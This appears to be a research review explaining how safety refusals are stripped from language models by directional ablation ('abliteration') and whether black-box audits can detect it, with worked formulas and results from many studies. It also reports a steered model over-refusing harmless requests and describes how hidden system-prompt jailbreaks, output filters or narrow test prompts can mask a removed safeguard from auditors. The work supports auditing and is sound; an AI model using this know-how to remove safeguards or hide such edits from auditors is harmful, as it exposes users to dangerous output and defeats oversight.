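# Can black-box audits detect the targeted removal of safety behaviour from deployed language models?

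## What is being removed, and what can an outside auditor see?

A large language model refuses when it declines a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful, such as a request for a phishing email. Researchers can often switch this behaviour off with a small edit. They subtract the model's average internal activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, scale the result to length one to get the "refusal direction", and delete the part of the activations that lies along it. Researchers call this edit directional ablation, and practitioners, who build it permanently into a model's weights, call it abliteration. The edited model can still answer ordinary questions much as before, so a user who never asks for anything harmful may have no reason to suspect the edit.

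People who depend on a model they do not control may want to know whether somebody has removed safety behaviour from it. Many of them can carry out only a black-box audit, in which they send prompts and examine the text the served model returns and, where the provider offers them, the probabilities for each word. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the model's weights to someone who can also inspect every component.

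### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a running vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

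pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the provider or user sets. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability falls on the top-scoring token. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

A model's weights are the values that training fixes, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes afresh for each prompt, and the residual stream consists of activations. Directional ablation, in its research form, changes activations while the model runs, whereas abliteration changes the weights to produce the same effect on every run.

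Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but no particular tendency to refuse requests. They then train it further on example conversations, including harmful requests followed by refusals, and usually also reward it for answers that human raters or other models prefer. The model learns to refuse in this second stage. Refusal depends on the same weights that produce everything else the model does, so there is no separate refusal component that an auditor could check for. The second stage also leaves much of the earlier knowledge in place, so removing refusal can unlock harmful answers without teaching the model anything new. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a common side effect of this training, and some people give it as their reason for abliterating models.

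### The model and the system around it

What a customer reaches through an app or an API (the interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers) is a deployed system with the model somewhere inside it. The provider usually places a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user may never see, ahead of the user's words. Separate filters may screen the incoming request and the outgoing answer. The provider also chooses the hardware and the numerical precision. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, the provider is often a company that had no part in training it. OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to hosted models, listed 813 endpoints when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) counted them for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. (An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it.)

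A harmful request can therefore be stopped by the input filter, the model or the output filter, and the user may see much the same apology each time. If the filters are good, a text-only audit can attribute refusals to a model that no longer makes them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where guardrails in the commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes graded levels of audit, would let auditors switch off the safety classifiers even at the lowest level, which ordinary customers cannot do.

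A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the system prompts for Grok on the platform X. They also cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outside auditor who detected these changes would have been wrong to conclude that anyone had edited the model.

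The distinction also matters legally. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that regulations such as the EU AI Act seek to give model providers and system providers different duties. Who is responsible for a failure to refuse may therefore depend on where the failure occurred.

### Other changes that can look like removal

Someone who ablates the refusal direction tries to remove one behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. Some other changes to a served model also lower its refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that it refuses.

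General fine-tuning is further training on new data, for example to improve a model's legal drafting. It can weaken refusal unintentionally. Someone can also use it to remove refusal deliberately, by training the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. In both cases, the training typically changes a large share of the weights and may affect the model's style and knowledge as well as its refusals. An auditor cannot tell from a low refusal rate alone whether fine-tuning or ablation produced it.

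Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The most common form, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. This shifts the whole output distribution slightly. The shift is not specific to refusal, and it is hard to see in text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantized versions, but accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

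That higher figure is relevant to substitution, in which the provider serves a different model, usually a cheaper one, under the advertised name. Cai and colleagues define substitution more broadly, to include quantized and fine-tuned variants. By their definition, a host that quietly served an abliterated copy would be substituting a model, though the copy would resemble the original far more closely than a rival's model does.

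A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so refusal returns once the prompt is removed. However, a provider could put a jailbreak in the hidden system prompt. Customers would then see the model stop refusing requests of every kind, as it might after an edit to the weights, and neither they nor an auditor could tell the two apart from the refusal rate.

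### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor's position depends on how much of the model the auditor can see and whether there is a reference model, meaning a trusted copy or record of the model as it should be. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| The auditor sees | Without a reference model | With a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The refusal rate as it stands | The gap between two refusal rates; differences in ordinary answers |
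| Text with token probabilities | How likely a refusal was, even where the model complied | Small shifts in probability, on any prompt |
| Weights | Internal activations, and how the model behaves after a trial edit | Which weights differ, and by how much |

Researchers have not settled on names for these rows. The first two make up black-box access as defined above. Charnock and colleagues would call the second one grey-box, and their category also includes access to some internal activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), by contrast, grey-box access means having deployment records, such as logs and system prompts, but not the model's internals. The term "grey-box access" in an audit report could therefore mean either. "White-box access", the bottom row, is less ambiguous and means that the auditor can inspect weights or activations.

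The value of each step down the table depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, number of queries and access to the target model. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring a classifier's bias between two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. The study did not test for missing refusals, so it gives a reason to measure the value of access for detecting them but does not show what that value is.

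Token probabilities are often unavailable. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a test request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, 710 answered. Of those, 164 (23%) returned probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Providers can also change the terms of access. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the cheapest form of monitoring there.

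For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the original and run it as a reference. For a proprietary model, the auditor usually has only a record of earlier answers, and comparing against it won't reveal an edit made before the record began. Even a perfect copy can give different output. Cai and colleagues set two open-weight models to always pick the most likely token and compared their local answers with those of several API services on 100 queries. The outputs never matched exactly, and differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause this.

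So the comparison has to be statistical, and two rates describe how good it is. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered models that a test wrongly flags, and power is the probability that it flags an altered model. Both rates matter, because a test that flags every model has perfect power but can't distinguish altered models from unaltered ones.

### Three questions, and who asks them

"Has this model been tampered with?" runs together three questions for which the evidence is of very different strength.

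**Has anything changed?** This is the easiest to answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). They repeat this for two services, or for one service at two times, and compute

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two samples and n is the number of tokens seen. To decide whether S is large, they shuffle the pooled responses into two random groups many times and count how often chance alone gives a value as high. They tried the method on 58 altered versions of each of five small models and obtained an average AUROC of 0.915. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random altered model above a random unaltered one; 0.5 is chance.) Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14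 a year. The altered versions came from fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, however, and none from directional ablation, so the figure cannot simply be carried over.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later did something similar with text alone. At the lowest temperature, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost tied, and a very small change in the weights is enough to break the tie. The auditor finds such prompts by trial, stores the answers and sends the prompts again later.

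Neither method identifies the cause of a change. The log-probability method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in more than four months, 34 of them on open-weight models. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

**Has refusal been removed?** To test this, the auditor needs harmful prompts and a judge, which is the keyword list, classifier or model that labels each response as a refusal or as harmful. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of such a test. The test scores each response for one chosen behaviour, compares the scores with those of a baseline model, and raises an alarm only when the two distributions differ by more than a tolerance the auditor sets in advance. The paper's own experiments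 used toxicity and translation quality. Such a test can show that a behaviour has shifted but not why, for the reasons given above. The result also depends on the baseline, because a model that never refused much has had nothing removed.

**How easily could refusal be removed?** A model that is still intact might refuse every harmful prompt in an audit and yet lose nearly all its refusals to a single edit. Models seem to differ in how easily refusal can be removed. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), the refusal left after direction-based removal was 36.9 percentage points higher in a newer OLMo model than in its predecessor. It was 10.7 points higher in the newer model of the Qwen pair, 4.7 higher in Gemma and 1.2 lower in Mistral Small. Because of run-to-run variation, each figure is uncertain by roughly 15 points either way, so only the OLMo difference is clearly more than noise.

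A customer of a hosting service falls in the top two rows of the table and mostly asks the first question, sometimes the second. If the model is open-weight, the customer can at least run the original for comparison. A platform that lists checkpoints for download is much better placed because it holds the weights of every checkpoint it hosts, and often the original model too, but the number of uploads makes auditing difficult. It may ask the second question of each new upload, and the third of any model that others are likely to modify.

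Regulators have reason to ask all three questions, and their access varies the most. *AI Forensics* treats an outside regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who depends on the model's owner for any deeper access. Invited investigators can face limits too. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, three researchers carried out the only outside inquiry. They had six days and could not query the main model involved. Under the EU's AI Act, however, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and may request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. Draft procedural rules would also have let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure,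 according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. With that kind of access, a regulator could work from the bottom row of the table.

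## How does deleting one direction test whether refusal is concentrated?

A model's refusal of a harmful request might depend on thousands of internal values acting together, or mostly on one particular combination of them, called the refusal direction. In the second case refusal is concentrated, and deleting that direction should stop the model from refusing without changing most of its other behaviour. Researchers test this with directional ablation, in which they measure the model's refusal rate before and after deleting the direction from its activations.

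Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They had first looked for a "refusal circuit", the specific components of the network that produce refusals, but the rough outline they found taught them little. In an earlier blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they proposed instead that many different harmful prompts lead a model to the same intermediate signal, and that the model refuses once the signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should block refusal, and injecting it when the prompt is harmless should cause refusal.

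### The arithmetic of the edit

Let h be the residual stream for one token at one layer. The refusal direction r is the average h on harmful prompts minus the average h on harmless ones, scaled to length one.

Suppose a toy model has three internal values instead of several thousand, and they average (4, 5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

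The dot product r·h measures how much of h lies along r. To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Ablation then subtracts exactly that amount of r:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

For an activation h = (2, 1, 3), r·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2, so the part of h along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). Now r·h′ = 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0, so nothing along r remains. The third value is still 3 because r's third value is 0.

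The formula also moves the two averages to the same point. The harmful average has 6.4 units along r and the harmless average has 1.4, and after ablation both become (0.16, −0.12, 1). Ablation therefore erases the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the place where the researcher measured it. Individual prompts can still differ in every other direction, of which a real model has thousands.

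A simpler edit would subtract the whole difference, (3, 4, 0), from every activation. That would move the harmful average to the harmless one, but it would also move the harmless average to (−2, −3, 1), where activations from neither set of prompts normally lie. Arditi and colleagues compared the two edits in Meta's Llama-3 8B. Both cut refusals to about 1%, but subtraction raised the model's prediction error on its own typical answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213. Ablation is the better test because it disturbs the model's other behaviour less.

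The edit can be written as h′ = (I − rrᵀ)h, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Researchers call the edit rank-one because the matrix it subtracts, rrᵀ, has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and multiplying any vector by rrᵀ gives a multiple of r. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 values, the edit removes one dimension and leaves 4,095.

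Deleting the component at only one layer might achieve little, because later layers could write it back in. Arditi and colleagues therefore remove the same r at every layer and for every token.

### Why the same edit works on weights

The vector that a layer adds to the residual stream is a product Wt, where W is a matrix of weights and t is an intermediate result that depends on the prompt. Instead of cleaning the stream after each addition, one can change W once:

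W′ = W − rrᵀW

The new matrix can't add anything along r. For any t, the dot product of r with W′t is r·(Wt) − (r·r)(r·(Wt)), and since r has length one, r·r = 1 and the two terms cancel. If the stream starts with no component along r and nothing later adds one, it never has one. Arditi and colleagues use this to prove that the edited weights and the running ablation give the same model, so the refusal rates they measured for one apply to the other.

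The change to each matrix, rrᵀW, is also rank-one. It can slightly alter nearly every number in the matrix, but only along one direction, r.

This permanent version spread widely. One of the project's supervisors said in a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, and that three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. The supervisor had expected little demand because people could already remove refusal cheaply by fine-tuning.

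### The original results

Arditi and colleagues ran the test on 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to estimate one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. Using a separate set of prompts, they then chose the candidate whose ablation suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it induced refusal and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

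The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten categories, including malware, fraud and harassment. The researchers had not used any of these instructions to find the direction. They scored each response in two ways. They counted it as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". They also used Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, to label it safe or unsafe.

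The unedited models refused nearly all the requests. In every model, deleting one direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. For Llama-3 8B, the share of responses with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

The gap between 1% and 15% arises because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that no such evidence exists. An edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid. By contrast, an edited Qwen 72B began with a standard refusal phrase and then gave an outline of what the user had asked for, so the phrase list would have counted its answer as a refusal.

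### Ruling out other explanations

Deleting r might lower the refusal rate even if refusal didn't depend on r, so researchers use three controls to check for other explanations.

Researchers can delete a randomly chosen direction to check whether deleting any direction would disrupt refusal. If the model still refuses, they can rule this out. The main experiments of Arditi and colleagues don't include this control, but later work does. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a state-space model, a type of language model that lacks the attention mechanism most others use. Attacks succeeded on 41.5% of harmful prompts when the model's own refusal direction was deleted, compared with 9.0% for a random direction. The contrast was starker in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), which scored how strongly a speech model's first word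 leaned towards refusal. Deleting the refusal direction changed the score by as much as 7.10 points, while deleting random directions never changed it by more than 0.02.

A change in wording does not show that an edit has affected the targeted behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied a behaviour other than refusal in two sets of 50 test runs. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, but had little effect on how often the behaviour appeared. It appeared 21 and 23 times without any edit, 19 and 23 times after the random ablation, and 9 and 5 times after ablating the fitted direction.

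The random control is also easier to pass than it looks, because it deletes almost nothing. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/n of a vector's squared length, or about 0.02% with 4,096 dimensions. The prompts differ a lot along the refusal direction, by contrast. A harder test is to delete a direction that came from the same procedure as the refusal direction but shouldn't matter. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give up correct answers under pressure, does this by also deleting a direction that had failed an earlier validation check. If deleting that direction changed behaviour too, the edit would be disturbing the model in some general way.

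Random directions used for comparison should also match the size of the real edit. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) added a direction to make Gemma 2 2B decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. This turned 30% or 40% of the wrong answers into refusals, depending on the direction's strength. Two random directions of equal size had a smaller effect, turning between 3% and 20% into refusals.

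Adding the direction while the model processes harmless prompts tests whether the direction itself causes refusal. Ablation might stop refusals by breaking something that refusal needs, such as the model's ability to work out what the user is asking, but adding a direction of that sort would not make the model refuse. In the toy example, adding (3, 4, 0) to the harmless average turns it into the harmful one, so the model should refuse if the hypothesis is right. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction for 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that such information could be dangerous.

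Researchers also check that the edited model still works, because a model that produces gibberish would also stop refusing. Arditi and colleagues found an average loss of less than 1% on general tests. Llama-3 70B fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. However, Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on the mathematics problems, and all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited one suggested reasons for the secrecy.

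Good exam scores don't guarantee that a model's answers to harmful prompts make sense. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes one condition in which the harm judge scored broken output as compliance, and excludes that condition from its evidence. The researchers could exclude it because they had checked the text for coherence, a step that counting refusals doesn't require.

### How many trials make the result reliable?

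A test on 100 prompts only estimates how often the model refuses, and the researcher usually picks the direction after trying many others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, designed a procedure that limits the chance of a false conclusion despite both problems. They tested the claim that a set of candidates contains at least one direction whose removal makes the model answer more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing.

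The researchers first searched for directions to remove. They computed candidates from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, tried every candidate on 24 instructions, and tried the best twelve on 100 more. They then registered the six best candidates, the claims they would test, and the number of queries they expected to need. The counted queries began only after this registration. For each query, the software drew a harmful instruction at random from a fixed pool of 572, removed one of the registered directions, and recorded whether the model refused. It drew with replacement, so an instruction could come up again and every query sampled the same population.

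After each batch, the procedure updates a measure of evidence. The simplest version compares two hypotheses about a candidate: that the model avoids refusing with probability 0.9, the threshold, or with some higher probability q. Each answer without a refusal multiplies the evidence by q/0.9, and each refusal multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.1. Once the evidence reaches 20, the procedure certifies the claim that the probability exceeds 0.9. If that claim is false, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the test runs. The researchers can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20 without weakening this guarantee.

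If q is set to 1 for a model that never refuses, each query multiplies the evidence by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and 29 queries are enough. The real procedure needs more, partly because q isn't known in advance and partly because it has to try all six candidates.

For Qwen2.5 3B, certifying the claim took 120 queries. The researchers then tested the certified direction on the whole pool of 572 harmful requests. The unedited model had refused 84.3% of them, and with the direction removed it refused none. A separate test, also using 120 queries, certified that adding a direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. The table gives the results for all seven models, with the 90% threshold for ablation.

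| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after ablation | Queries to certify ablation | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% → 1.4% | 200 | 7.5% → 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% → 0.2% | 120 | 6.9% → 97.9% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% → 0.5% | 192 | 0.9% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% → 0.0% | 120 | 1.8% → 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 0.2% | 200 | 0.8% → 99.8% |
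| SmolLM2 1.7B | 47.9% → 0.0% | 120 | 2.1% → under 50% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 6.1% → 0.0% | 120 | 3.3% → under 50% |

The last row shows why the certificate should be reported with the original model's refusal rate. SmolLM2 360M refused only 6.1% of harmful requests before the edit, yet it passed as easily as Qwen2.5 3B, because the certificate covers only how rarely the edited model refuses. He and colleagues acknowledge that ablation reveals little about the two SmolLM2 models. The addition test did separate them from the others, because no candidate direction could make either of them refuse half of the harmless requests.

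The figure of 120 also excludes most of the work. The search took between 2,760 and 4,680 generated responses per model, and testing the best twelve took another 1,200. The guarantee applies only to the pool of 572 instructions from public benchmarks, not to every harmful request someone might make.

The judge only checked for a refusal phrase in the first 12 tokens of the response, and the software stored only a yes or no. A model that produced nonsense, or that began helpfully and then backed out, would have counted as not refusing. The second case occurred in *Centered Ablation* (2026), where a related edit removed the opening refusal from Gemma-2-9B, but 116 of 240 responses deflected the request later. So the certificate establishes that these models no longer open with a refusal, but not how many of them go on to give a harmful answer.

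### Does refusal lie where the edit works?

He and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals "depend on one direction". For the requests they tested, the results support this only in the sense that removing the direction nearly always stopped the opening refusal. Removing a different direction might also work, and the results don't show what computation leads up to this direction or follows from it.

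Many parts of a network could detect different kinds of harm and all write their results along r, and many later parts could read r and compose the refusal. Deleting r would leave most of this machinery in place but stop it from producing refusals. The 2024 blog post reports only a partial understanding of how the model computes the direction from harmful text and how it turns the direction into a refusal. "Concentrated" therefore refers to the space of activations, where refusal seems to pass through one dimension out of thousands. The layers and components involved may still be spread across the network.

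Another concern is that the edit may work by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines experiments in which a researcher copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. Methods that learn which part to copy often change the output more than copying the entire state does. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction had three times the effect of copying the whole state. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have had an opposite effect about twice as large as that of the whole. The method had found a part with an unusually large effect because its training rewarded large effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole state,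 most of the excess disappeared.

For safety work, they conclude that removing a behaviour with a learned direction shows that the behaviour can be changed. To find out whether the network itself produces the behaviour through that place, a researcher needs a comparison that involves no learning, such as copying the whole state. An edit trained to suppress refusal could work by another route and leave the model's usual route intact.

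This criticism applies less to refusal than it would to a trained edit. Arditi and colleagues calculate their direction as a difference of averages, and Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under certain conditions, a direction of this kind produces no excess. However, Arditi and colleagues, like He and colleagues, choose among many candidates by how well each suppresses refusal, and that choice may also favour large effects, though more mildly. The question remains open because Tanyel and Ayvaz tested copying rather than deletion, and only in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They say their numbers don't carry over to ablation.

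Some of the original results suggest that refusal can survive the edit. Arditi and colleagues also tested their edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public collection. Without a system prompt, 62.9% of the edited Llama-2 70B's responses counted as harmful. With the model's default system prompt, which tells it to be safe and avoid harmful content, the figure was 4.4%. The prompt evidently influenced the model through something other than the deleted direction. The edited Qwen models behaved differently. The same Llama-2 prompt lowered Qwen 7B's figure only from 79.2% to 75.5%. One direction may therefore account for nearly all refusals in one model and setting but far fewer in another.

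The edit doesn't seem to delete the model's knowledge of harm either. The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of removing it, and Arditi and colleagues say that it might really represent "harm" or "danger". Their method can't separate these possibilities, because the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. They also found the direction in four base models, which have had no safety training and do not refuse. In those models, it responded strongly to harmful prompts and weakly to harmless ones. Safety training seems to have connected refusal to a distinction that the models could already make.

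Removing the direction left the model with some ability to distinguish requests it should accept from those it should reject. Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama-3 8B to sort five requests this way. It said it should accept the detective story and the list of tourist attractions in Paris, and reject the other three, which were harmful or explicit. The original model sorted them the same way. This is a single example, and the edited model's reasons were muddled, but it suggests that an auditor who asks an abliterated model what it would refuse may get the same answer the unedited model would have given.

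## Is refusal still concentrated in newer and larger models?

Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in models released in 2023 and 2024, none of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. Deleting one direction still removes most refusals from many newer models, including one with 320 billion parameters. However, some refusals survive the edit, and one version of it failed completely on a recent Gemma model. Researchers also disagree about whether "one direction" was ever quite accurate.

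### Alternatives to a single direction

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reviews several papers that find more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent, the optimisation method also used to train models, instead of taking a difference of averages. They found whole families of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. If r₁ and r₂ belong to a cone, so does any mixture a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ with positive a₁ and a₂.

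If refusal occupies a cone with k dimensions, deleting one direction might leave the model able to refuse through the others. A researcher can delete k perpendicular directions together:

h′ = h − r₁(r₁·h) − … − rₖ(rₖ·h)

This edit has rank k. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that deleting one direction can change the effect of another, even when the two are perpendicular, so the result of the edit is hard to predict from geometry alone.

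Other work suggests that the extra directions matter less than one might expect from their number. Joad and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. Pan and colleagues (2025) found one dominant direction in Llama-3 8B and several weaker ones, including one related to role-play. So a model can represent refusal in several dimensions even though deleting one of them is enough to stop the model refusing.

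Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) dispute something else. They describe refusal as an affine function of the activations, which means a linear function plus a constant. Directional ablation sets the component along r to zero, as if zero meant "no reason to refuse". In the toy example from the previous section, however, the harmless average has 1.4 units along r. An affine edit would set the component to 1.4 instead:

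h′ = h − r(r·h) + 1.4r

The affine edit moves the harmful average from (4, 5, 1) to (1, 1, 1), which is the harmless average. Plain ablation moves both averages to (0.16, −0.12, 1), which is not where either started. The affine account may explain some of ablation's side effects, but it still uses a single direction, so it is consistent with refusal being concentrated.

### Is safety more concentrated than other concepts?

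Many concepts occupy only a few directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, so a small number is less remarkable than it sounds. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared three models before and after chat training. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the model's activations before training from its activations after. Nakamura then measured concentration as the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the total squared size of these differences.

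Safety was concentrated in about 12 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, 17 in Gemma 2 9B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B, out of at least 3,584. Contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French or questions against statements, took up only 1.9 to 2.7 times as many directions, so safety was modestly more concentrated than these other concepts. In Qwen, the change that training made on ordinary factual questions was almost as concentrated as the change on harmful ones.

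The measurement is also easy to get wrong. Chat models normally receive prompts in formatting that marks the user's turn, while the earlier models receive plain text. When Nakamura compared the two without matching the formatting, the count was 2.0 to 3.9 times too high. Even the corrected figures mostly reflect one average shift that harmful and harmless requests share. After Nakamura subtracted that shift, the count rose to between 76 and 80.

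To see which of the directions affected behaviour, Nakamura deleted the top three in a band of middle layers and sent the models 100 harmful prompts. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 99% to 0%, Qwen's from 96% to 54% and Llama's from 97% to 80%. Deleting three random directions instead left all three models refusing at least 94% of the prompts. Deleting one direction was enough for Gemma, whereas Qwen's refusals almost disappeared only after about 20 deletions.

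Yet He and colleagues stopped nearly all of Qwen2.5 7B's opening refusals by deleting one direction. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues picked the candidates that suppressed refusal most, while Nakamura ranked directions by how much training had changed the activations along them. That ranking predicts behaviour poorly, since deleting the second-ranked direction alone had no effect on refusal in Llama. The number of directions linked to refusal therefore depends partly on how researchers look for them, and a high number doesn't show that refusal would be difficult to remove.

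### A model with 320 billion parameters

In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) tested a much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so about 18 billion of the model's 320 billion parameters are active at a time. The paper is a preprint from a company, Continuum AI, which has not released the code for the study, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

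The researchers divided the relevant weights into three groups and measured refusal on 256 harmful prompts not used to find the direction. The unedited model refused 94.9% of them. Editing one group at a time lowered this by 1.6, 3.9 or 14.8 percentage points, depending on the group. Editing all three lowered it by 77.6 points, to 17.3%. The separate effects add up to 20.3 points, so about three quarters of the total effect appeared only when the researchers edited the groups together.

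One plausible explanation is that all three groups can write along the refusal direction, so any group left intact still supplies enough of the signal. Shi and colleagues are more cautious and say that the result describes the edit, not where the model represents refusal. Either way, a researcher who edited only one group would have wrongly concluded that the model's refusals were robust.

Deleting a random direction had no detectable effect on refusal. The model refused 99.3% of one set of prompts before the deletion and 98.7% after, and 92.0% of a second set both before and after. The researchers drew only one random direction, so this control is weaker than it could be.

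The edited model still refused between 8% and 48% of the harmful prompts in each of seven public collections, and its refusal rate varied by topic. In one collection, the model refused at least 96% of requests in every category before the edit. Afterwards, it refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods and services. In another collection, the edited model refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime.

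Shi and colleagues tested whether these resistant categories had their own directions by fitting new sets of directions to prompts about violence, sexual content and hate, using every rank from 1 to 12. If they did, deleting more directions should have eliminated these refusals. On 73 other prompts from the same categories, the refusal rate fell from 98.6% to between 20% and 47%, depending on the rank, but it didn't fall steadily as the rank increased.

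The lowest rates may also overstate the edit's effect. At higher ranks, up to 20.5% of the answers hit the length limit before the judge could classify them as refusals or compliance, which lowers the refusal rate without making the model more helpful. The researchers also fitted each rank separately, so some of the variation between ranks is chance. None of the twelve fairly small edits removed these refusals entirely, but the experiment doesn't show what sustains them.

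Because the result is uneven, an auditor's choice of prompts matters. An auditor who tested this edited model only on violent requests would see it refuse most of them and might conclude that it was unedited.

### Newer releases compared with their predecessors

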